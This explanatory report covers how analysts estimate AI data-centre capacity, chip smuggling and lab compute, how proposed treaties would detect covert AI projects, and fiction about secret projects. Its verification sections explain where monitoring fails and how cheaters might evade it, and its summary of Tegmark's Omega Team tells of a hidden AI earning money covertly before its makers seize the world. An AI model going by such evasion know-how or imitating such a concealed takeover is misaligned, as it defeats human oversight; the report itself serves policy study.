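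Spending provides another rough check on data-centre capacity. Epoch estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with roughly two-thirds going to servers and networks. At that rate, the $9 billion the White House approved for spy agencies would pay for about 240 MW.

### How far off the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. At the two sites where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and elsewhere they were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. These results overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch tuned it partly on the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the tuning. Further analysis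 suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 200 MW could therefore be anywhere from 143 to 280 MW, and one in five such sites would fall outside that range.

Epoch's worst published mistake was in its power estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The researchers had treated the cooling units as evaporative towers, but later learned that they were air-cooled condensers, which need a different calculation. They caught the mistake because the estimate was absurd, and might not have noticed it for some time at a site where it only doubled the estimate.

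Using several sources for one site makes such mistakes less likely, because sources such as a company's statement and a count of cooling fans tend to be wrong for different reasons. Epoch has six estimates of the power per building at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, some from direct reports and others from its own models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

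### The half that is not on the map

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its paper *AI data centers* gave 44% in September, based on 86 sites. The interval is wide partly because Epoch also has to estimate the world total, which it does from chip sales. Between 21% and 70% of the world's AI compute could therefore be at sites the map leaves out.

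The roughly half of AI compute missing from Epoch's data is not necessarily hidden. An unlisted data centre may well be openly identified by its owner. Epoch works mainly on the largest sites, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and adds a planned site only once construction has begun. Data centres smaller than 100 MW could together hold a great deal of compute without any of them attracting much attention. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of chips, yet it has no obvious fans on the outside.

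A data centre's absence from the map is therefore weak evidence of concealment. Suppose the map would miss 95% of concealed compute (an invented figure). It misses about 54% of all compute, nearly all of which is presumably ordinary. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.8, which would raise a 1% probability of concealment to 1.7%. The absence of a huge American campus would be stronger evidence, since Epoch would normally have found and listed it.

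Coverage of China is thinner. Most sites on the map are still American, although Epoch now includes smaller sites abroad to balance it. Local governments in the United States often put permits online, whereas in many other countries researchers have to rely on images and scattered announcements. It can also be unclear who owns a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute unless it requires suppliers to identify their customers, though it expresses hope that officials secretly have a good estimate.

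### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch's most detailed public study of a Chinese site, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), covers Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. It describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and one of its roofs has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average and need more cooling, so the northern buildings probably don't contain many. An analyst who only counted buildings would have greatly overestimated the campus's AI computing capacity.

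That left four finished buildings with dense cooling, which together could support 286 MW of IT power. The researchers then had to work out which were running. In one picture, water vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves between a satellite's recordings of different colours. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) adds that cars had appeared in front of one building by May.

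By August, three of the four buildings were running. The dates are approximate because Epoch had only seven high-resolution pictures of the campus. One building still had a crane over it on 5 March and was running on 12 May, so it could have started at any time in between. Epoch guesses from a local government notice that the fourth building will open in December.

Epoch estimates that the three buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, and use 170 MW. Epoch reduced these figures to allow for empty racks, using an occupancy rate of about 76% that was reported for the whole surrounding district and may not apply to Huawei's buildings. Epoch puts the total at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

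Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. This is decent evidence that none of those hubs openly contains a Chinese data centre comparable to Colossus 2, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the country. By August, Horinger had used about 11% of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Some of the rest will be in sites that Epoch has already studied, and others in ordinary server halls too small for it to cover. The pictures of Horinger show large banks of cooling equipment, and nobody has yet reported this kind of evidence at Beijing Military City.

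### Checking what companies announce

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite pictures with public statements about two sites. One is in Ajman, where the Emirati company Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre. A picture from the previous day shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter, so the announcement was accurate.

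On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The opening date also changed. In 2024 the company said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it said an "initial project phase" would end in December 2026. Anyone adding up announced capacity in late 2025 would have counted 100 MW that did not yet exist.

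In April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, though the local authorities had offered permits for only 15 temporary ones in 2024. The study calls this a clear violation. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In July it got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. It would count as concealment if xAI had misled the officials or failed to report turbines it had to report, but the turbines stood outdoors, where anyone in a plane could count them.

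Somebody still had to suspect a problem and arrange the flight. In a study of satellite pictures, the Federation of American Scientists concludes that they work best for following construction at a known site, and are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or watching what happens inside a finished one. It also reports that Epoch's calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The study is not an independent test of Epoch's method, because its author helped to annotate Epoch's pictures of Colossus.

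Heat-sensing satellites may help monitor finished data centres. One launched in March 2026 can pick out details 3.5 metres across, which might be enough to tell a hot, busy data hall from an idle one.

### Chips smuggled to China

Analysts can also count chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have reached the country anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

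Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. One estimate begins with indictments and news investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or were diverted. Two cases make up nine-tenths of this. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch reduces the number. It then allows for smuggling that nobody noticed:

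total smuggled = chips in known cases that reached China / detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that appear in known cases. This approach gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise for customers. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers that journalists found by a range for each dealer's annual chip sales, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. This gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined estimate gives more weight to the one based on legal cases.

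Most of the uncertainty in the case-based estimate comes from the detection rate, which is largely a guess. Epoch uses a median of about 25%. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. Epoch's median figures imply that very roughly 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China. Dividing that by different detection rates shows how much depends on the guess:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled |
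|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 H100e |
| 25% | 520,000 H100e |
| 60% | 217,000 H100e |
| 80% | 163,000 H100e |

Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. But those figures are also estimates, because researchers can't count undetected fraud directly either. Epoch's better argument is that catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier shipments, which should make detection more common here than in, say, drug smuggling.

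The two estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. The top of each interval is about nine or ten times the bottom, so the two would have overlapped even if one estimate had been three times too high. They also share some evidence. The dealer-based estimate follows a model from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and so does an earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e by the analyst Aqib Zakaria. Because the three similar totals rest partly on the same material, they are much weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

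The smugglers are hiding information from American officials who are entitled to it, but that doesn't mean a concealed laboratory has the chips. Reporters found many dealers handling dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, which suggests many separate buyers. Many of those buyers may be ordinary companies running ordinary products.

### Who uses the chips

Even when Epoch estimates a site's size correctly, it often can't tell who is using the site or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, often under secret terms. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a model trained in a SpaceX building may not belong to SpaceX.

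Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses AI chips separately from who owns them. It relies on financial filings, companies' disclosures about their power capacity, other analysts' estimates and Epoch's own work on data centres.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
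| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over time, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. For Google DeepMind, Epoch has to guess how Google's large stock of compute is divided between the lab, cloud customers and other products. The resulting estimate has an interval about 1.5 million H100e wide, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire compute. According to Epoch, one million H100e would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, so a large unannounced project inside Google could fit within that interval.

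The figures are also totals, so they can't be used to separate secret work from public work. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half to run models for customers. A company can move chips from one use to the other without changing its rooftop equipment.

Only the companies can supply that breakdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's allocation. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the numbers from inside the company, so that the public would not have to take the company's word for them.

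### How little compute a strong model may need

Observers can also infer less about a model from the compute used for it than many people assumed. On 4 December Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

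Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the 10²⁶ figure. The figure reflects well on the company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But Anthropic has also used it to argue for stricter rules on itself. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing such numbers puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ operations, although McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most developers.

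California's SB 53 uses the same number as its threshold and counts fine-tuning toward it. According to the first comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has clarified that its figure also includes the later stages of training. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the law's definition, and the gap in the threshold is already a practical problem.

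The figure also changes how big a building outsiders need to look for. At peak speed, Horinger's 81,000 H100e perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Assuming a training run achieved 40% of that, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would need just under five months. At 700 watts per chip, and with Epoch's overhead factor of 1.74, that cluster would draw about 12 MW. Epoch expects to miss many sites that draw less than 100 MW.

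This makes a strong model sound easier to produce than it is. The final training run is only part of the work. In 2024, OpenAI spent most of its research compute on experiments and other research. A team that had to discover Anthropic's methods on its own would need much more than 10²⁶ operations, though one that had stolen or copied them might not. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

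backslashN calls the news really bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan wrote "most" models, so the strongest ones may well have used more. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0, a model from Anthropic's most capable line, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods discovered since then would cut this to about 10²⁶. These are guesses, and Kaplan's post had just led him to halve his estimate of the compute behind an earlier Claude model, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to 25,000.

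## Studies of how a hidden AI project would be detected

Since at least 2023, researchers have studied how governments could catch a country secretly breaking an international agreement to limit AI. No such agreement exists, so the studies describe inspections that nobody has carried out. They are still the most detailed attempts to identify the evidence that would expose a covert project, meaning one whose backers hide its existence from people entitled to know about it.

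### How an agreement changes the question

An article on the security website War on the Rocks gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and to forbid undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight similar proposals. Four specify a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold.

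Under deals like these, any undeclared project is a violation, which removes the hardest part of today's problem. Companies now need not declare most of their private AI work, so an outsider who finds an unlisted data centre learns almost nothing. In the previous section's example, a site's absence from a public map raised the probability of concealment only from 1% to 1.7%, because about half of all ordinary compute is missing from the map too. Suppose instead that every owner must register its chips, that clerical errors leave 2% of honest compute off the register, and that 95% of concealed compute is missing from it (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then 95/2, or 47.5, and a site's absence from the register raises the probability of concealment from 1% to about 32%.

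A refusal to answer would also be stronger evidence of a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that inspectors could presume a country that won't cooperate is breaking the rules.

The studies assume that a government is breaking a treaty and so has a strong reason to disguise the building, which makes detection harder. A company that may lawfully train a model in private has little reason to do this. The studies also assume that inspectors have far more access than anybody has now, so their estimates can't simply be applied to today's AI companies.

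### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues wrote their paper for the research organisation RAND, drawing on published work and 18 expert interviews. They consider only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They divide the inspectors' job into four tasks:

1. Confirm that declarations describe the work accurately.
2. Confirm that the declared work follows the rules.
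3. Confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody has undeclared data centres, or large scattered collections of chips.

A covert project would have to use either a known data centre for undeclared work or chips that inspectors don't know about. Nothing suggests that the unreleased models of 2026 ran outside their developers' ordinary data centres.

Inspectors could use compute accounting to check a known data centre. They would estimate how much work the chips could have done, subtract the declared work, and see whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips and inspectors can account for its work over 90 days to within 5%. The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running the whole time, which at 40% of peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 30 times the limit in the strictest proposal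 but less than a third of California's threshold, so the inspection could be precise enough for an agreement that used California's threshold but not for one that used the strictest limit.

A government that wanted to cheat would presumably do so where inspectors were weakest. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the overall chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance of catching it at the task inspectors do worst. If inspectors would notice undeclared work in a known data centre 95% of the time but find an unknown data centre only 30% of the time (these figures are also invented), the overall chance of detection is about 30%, and raising the 95% to 99% would not improve it.

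### Six layers of verification

The RAND paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip functions | Use security features inside the chips to log what they run | Severe security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
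| Analog sensors | Measure power use and the like, to check that declared work adds up | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well they lie |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence from human sources, signals and computer networks | Hard for third parties to check |

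Inspectors also need a way to examine a model without getting a copy of it, since no developer will hand its best model to a rival. One option is a sealed computer that both sides have checked. The developer loads its model, the inspector loads a test, and the computer outputs only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".

Baker and colleagues think the three layers based on people could offer some assurance with fairly little preparation. They expect that cheaters could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat satellite pictures and public records only as supplements, though outsiders today have little else.

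Having six layers helps because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a project and they were independent, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but that looks doubtful for an undeclared data centre. A tap or a power meter monitors only chips that inspectors already know about, so the hardware layers would reveal a hidden site mainly by showing that registered chips had gone missing. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how many people know the secret, as does the leak model in an earlier section. If the three hardware layers succeed or fail together, and the three personnel layers do too, the six layers provide only two independent chances of detection, and the probability of exposing the project falls from 98% to 75%.

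Detection need not be certain to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, borrows a rule from computer security, under which cheating does not pay when:

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

The post also points out that a cheat who must stay hidden loses everything with one mistake. A 10% chance of detection each year, for example, becomes a 65% chance over ten years. But this assumes that each year's chance is independent, and a method that cannot detect a site in its first year may still be unable to in its tenth. The risk of detection is also less of a deterrent to a government that believes a secret lead in AI would let it dominate its rivals, because hardly any penalty would outweigh that gain.

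### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that physical inspections of data centres could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stayed there. A less intrusive method would locate each chip from its responses to signals from servers around the world, but this probably needs chips with better protection against tampering. They say most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research. One of the quicker ones, a secure processor that would sit beside an existing AI chip and check its work, could probably be designed and tested in under two years.

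*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, seems more pessimistic. It assesses what states could verify today and what they could verify after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could after those five years. This would require new monitoring hardware inside data centres and a jointly checked data centre that could run tests without exposing secrets.

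Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, think many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon. The two reports differ mostly in what they assume governments would tolerate. Scher and Thiergart assume enough political will to let inspectors in, and inspectors with good access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and spy agencies will be using AI for secret work that may itself need checking, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that developers can train a model across several distant data centres with little loss. If governments did let inspectors in, much of the new hardware would be unnecessary at first.

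Researchers disagree more sharply about the value of human sources. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The historical cases favour the more cautious view, since Biopreparat stayed hidden for about fifteen years despite its huge staff, and governments believed the wrong informant about Iraq.

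Scher and Thiergart advise governments to find hidden data centres by tracking chips from the factory instead of hoping to spot secret buildings. Tracking looks practical for new chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory, and one, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors. Chips that owners already have when the agreement starts are harder to track.

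Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as models need less compute. They think outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They admit that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one. That analysis tested whether the program could recognise data centres in pictures, which is easier than finding them in a large country.

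The reports agree on a good deal, especially that chips are the best thing to monitor. But they are not independent, because Aaron Scher worked on both the 2024 report and the Oxford one, and Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND paper and the Oxford one.

### The covert project in a plan for 2040

AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote the essay on secret AGI, has made numerical estimates about a specific covert project. Its *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. When it came out in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a prescription for slowing everything down. AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

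In the scenario, both countries move their chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can watch the other's chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the governments would find existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. The authors estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of all chips this way.

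The remaining 1.5% is not the size of the covert project. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would be 3 million, but the covert project in one branch has only about 500,000. The Covert Project Supplement helps explain the difference. It estimates, with an 80% interval, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal, did the job competently, and avoided giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The table converts the figures using the 200 million total.

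| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not located, in Alexander's account | 1.5% | 3,000,000 |
| Top of the supplement's range | 1.4% | 2,800,000 |
| The supplement's median | About 0.75% | 1,500,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Bottom of the supplement's range | 0.1% | 200,000 |

The 1.5% appears to be roughly the top of the range, and Alexander treats it as the most that China could hide. The project of 500,000 is a third of the median. Neither the median nor the range accounts for the chance that someone discovers the project after the deal begins.

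### Why the authors expect it to be slow

In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, so the open effort has about 200 times as much compute as the hidden one. The authors regard compute as a key driver of progress. Alexander reports their estimate that even a project with the full 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

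Ideas are harder to keep from a covert project than chips. Laboratories in the scenario have to be open about their research, so a hidden team could read about each new algorithm. The paper therefore proposes that the legal laboratories limit algorithmic progress and advance mainly by adding chips, which the hidden team can't copy.

This argument is more about how far the covert project would fall behind than about how dangerous it would be. Running at 40% of peak speed, 500,000 H100e would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that. If the hidden team had comparable methods, it could easily train models like today's, and only the advance from those to far more powerful models would be slow.

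The authors admit to a lot of uncertainty about covert projects. Their intuitions differed while they were writing, and they list the subject as needing more research. But they are very confident that no such project would still be hidden in 2040, partly because they expect reliable lie detectors and better monitoring by then. Without those advances, they still think detection is very likely, but they are less sure.

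Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* collects some of their other concessions. Individual authors give the whole plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and they estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. They also say that many of the monitoring systems don't exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

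Friedman also disputes the claim that the system would work without trust, because each side would still have to trust inspectors, equipment and the other side's first declaration of how much compute it has. The declaration matters for the 98.5% because inspectors can't know what share of the chips they have found unless they know the total.

Public records are nowhere near that good. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to an owning company. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million chips (5%) would remain unaccounted for. Governments that can demand sales records should do better, but honest records are least likely to exist for smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled to China has an interval more than a million H100 equivalents wide.

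### How much electricity it would need

A project of this size would need a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart use a figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips, which gives:

500,000 / 100,000 × 130 MW = 650 MW

Newer chips do more work per watt, and the three recent American sites for which Epoch AI lists both power and compute need noticeably less power for the same compute. Stargate Abilene has 1,019,000 H100e and 824 MW of IT power, or about 81 MW per 100,000 H100e. The figure is 83 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and 85 MW for Colossus 2. At those rates, the covert project's computing equipment would draw between 404 and 425 MW, and cooling and other overheads might bring the total to about 500 MW.

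If all of that were in one place today, it would be hard to miss. Only a handful of known data centres are as large, and the project would have about six times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger campus, which outsiders found and measured. It would also be five times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to hide.

But the scenario is set a few years from now. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Two more years at that rate would cut the equipment's power use to around 160 MW, slightly less than that of the three running buildings at Horinger. Ordinary data centres will also have become bigger and more common by then. The calculation also gives the power of the whole project, which could be spread across several buildings.

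### Detection rates that nobody has observed

All these figures are expert judgements. Nobody has caught or missed a violation of an AI treaty, so there is no record to check whether inspectors would find 30% of covert projects or 98%. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 promising methods, with a separate group for finding covert projects, and ranks them by what it calls an informal assessment of costs and benefits. This ranking is a sensible way to set research priorities, but it does not provide a detection rate.

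The studies also cover missed projects more thoroughly than false alarms, which could be just as damaging. Chips break, owners scrap them, and companies go bankrupt and lose their records. If 2% of the world's chips dropped off the register for innocent reasons, the gap would be larger than the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects governments to miss. Missing paperwork could then look like a hidden stockpile, as it did in Iraq. If both governments stayed calm, it would help to respond to ambiguous evidence in stages, as Baker and colleagues suggest, starting with a request for clarification, then closer inspection, and then a temporary shutdown of the chips in question.

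The War on the Rocks article argues that every extra measure of assurance, such as closer inspection, may expose valuable secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves doubt, which opponents of the deal at home can use to demand still more assurance. Better tools for analysing what inspectors collect would make this problem worse in one way, because they would reveal more about lawful secret work as well as about violations.

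Improving algorithms may be the most serious problem, since they let a hidden project use less compute, which is harder for inspectors to find. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 500,000 H100e today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). After about three and a half years it would reach 10,000 H100e, the size below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to get much harder. If limits on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, this would take about 15 years. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back a given capability indefinitely, and see it as a way to give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences. The plan for 2040 needs more than a decade, so it depends at least as much on slowing research as on finding chips.

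## Forecasts and fiction about secret AI projects

A story or forecast about a hidden AI project sometimes resembles later events so closely that readers wonder whether the writer had inside information. American investigators asked the same question in 1944, after a science fiction magazine described an atomic bomb while the real one was still secret.

### "Deadline"

In 1943 Cleve Cartmill, a minor science fiction writer, suggested a story about a "super-bomb" to John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Campbell had studied at MIT and read whatever he could find on atomic energy. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017), he replied with several letters that amounted to a crash course in building a bomb. Cartmill put the explanations almost word for word into "Deadline", published in the March 1944 issue. Its hero, an agent of the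 "Seilla", goes behind the lines of the "Sixa" to destroy their bomb.

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and radio stations not to mention atomic fission, uranium and several related subjects. Arthur Riley of the Army's Counter-Intelligence Corps arrived at Campbell's office on 8 March 1944, and Campbell lectured him on the long public history of atomic energy. Riley also questioned two men who had recently lunched with Campbell, including an engineer who did classified research at Bell Labs. Both told him the story contained only easily available information. In California, another agent recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had the letter carrier ask him about the story. Cartmill boasted at first that he had relied on his own general knowledge. When an agent confronted him in May, he produced Campbell's letters.

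The investigators had therefore traced the technical passages to Campbell, and Campbell's knowledge to open sources. SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve* also states that Cartmill used only information available in a public library. That may not be entirely right, because a reader of the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog quotes a letter of January 1940 in which Campbell describes spending half a day with nuclear researchers at Columbia University. But President Roosevelt did not approve exploring a bomb until October 1941, so those researchers had no bomb project to leak.

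Security officers still objected. W. B. Parsons, an intelligence officer at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accepted that the facts might be public but thought collecting them in one place was dangerous. Campbell received a stern letter and published no more atomic war stories for about a year.

### Why the match did not show a leak

Cartmill's story was less accurate than its reputation suggests. Wellerstein (2014) writes in *Death dust, 1941* that Cartmill was right about making a bomb from separated uranium-235 but that there was little truth in the specifics. Campbell had told him, as "fact, not theory", that researchers already had pounds of the material, but in August 1943 the plants that would produce it in quantity were still under construction. Campbell also thought the explosion might blow a piece of a continent off the planet. A writer with a source inside the project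 would probably have avoided at least the mistake about the uranium supply.

Mistakes can also help identify a source. In *The Last Secret*, a 1944 thriller that worried the censors too, a physicist explains that a ten-pound uranium bomb would blast a hole 25 miles across. The New York Times had printed the same absurd figure in August 1941, in a report of a science writer's complaint about censorship, so the novel's figure evidently came from the newspaper.

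Some correct details were good guesses. In a July 1941 magazine article, Campbell named Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as American scientists pursuing atomic power, and Vannevar Bush as the official in charge of defence research. All three were involved in the government's uranium work. Wellerstein points out that Urey had won a Nobel Prize for separating isotopes and Lawrence for work with particle accelerators, so they were the obvious people to name. The article wrongly placed the physicist Niels Bohr at Princeton when he was in occupied Denmark.

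The New York Review of Science Fiction describes two more cases. Officials took an interest in a Superman newspaper strip of April 1945 in which a cyclotron bombards the hero with electrons. The writer later said he had found the machine in a popular magazine from 1935. The novelist Philip Wylie wrote a story about Nazis hiding atomic bombs in Wyoming, and his editor sent it to Washington for approval. Army Intelligence reportedly put Wylie under house arrest until officials had checked his file. Nobody has shown that any of these four stories came from a leak. They show that several writers could alarm the project's guards without inside information, though four cases are too few to establish a rate.

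The official reaction revealed more than the stories did. Anyone could guess that the Army might want an atomic bomb, but after March 1944 Campbell knew that the Army cared enough to send an officer to see him.

### Secret teams in AI stories

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside an AI company. Their colleagues know the team is trying to build general AI but assume it is decades from succeeding. When the team succeeds, it tells nobody. Its AI earns money from small online jobs and then from films and other products, which customers buy without knowing that an AI made them. The team eventually takes over the world.

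The team's ambition is a shallow secret, but its success is a deep one, much as Pozen distinguished a weapons programme from a nuclear weapons programme. Tegmark wrote the tale to start a discussion, not to report or predict anything, so it isn't evidence about whether such a team exists. An outsider could still use it to decide where to look, for example at a company that sells far more work than its staff could produce.

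In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have "some form of government AGI project". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks this forecast as open, because national security agencies are increasingly involved but there is no project yet and the deadline has not passed. Since then, the White House has agreed on its review framework with companies, and the NSA has reportedly asked them to pause some research. Officials have gained influence over models that companies build, but that is still some way from the government building one. However, "some form" is vague enough that people could disagree in 2028 about whether a large Pentagon contract counts.

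### *AI 2027*

The most detailed scenario is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through a series of models called Agent-0 to Agent-5. The main events that concern secrecy all come in 2027:

- **January:** OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. About 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know the model's full abilities, as do some Chinese spies.
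- **February:** OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. China then steals it.
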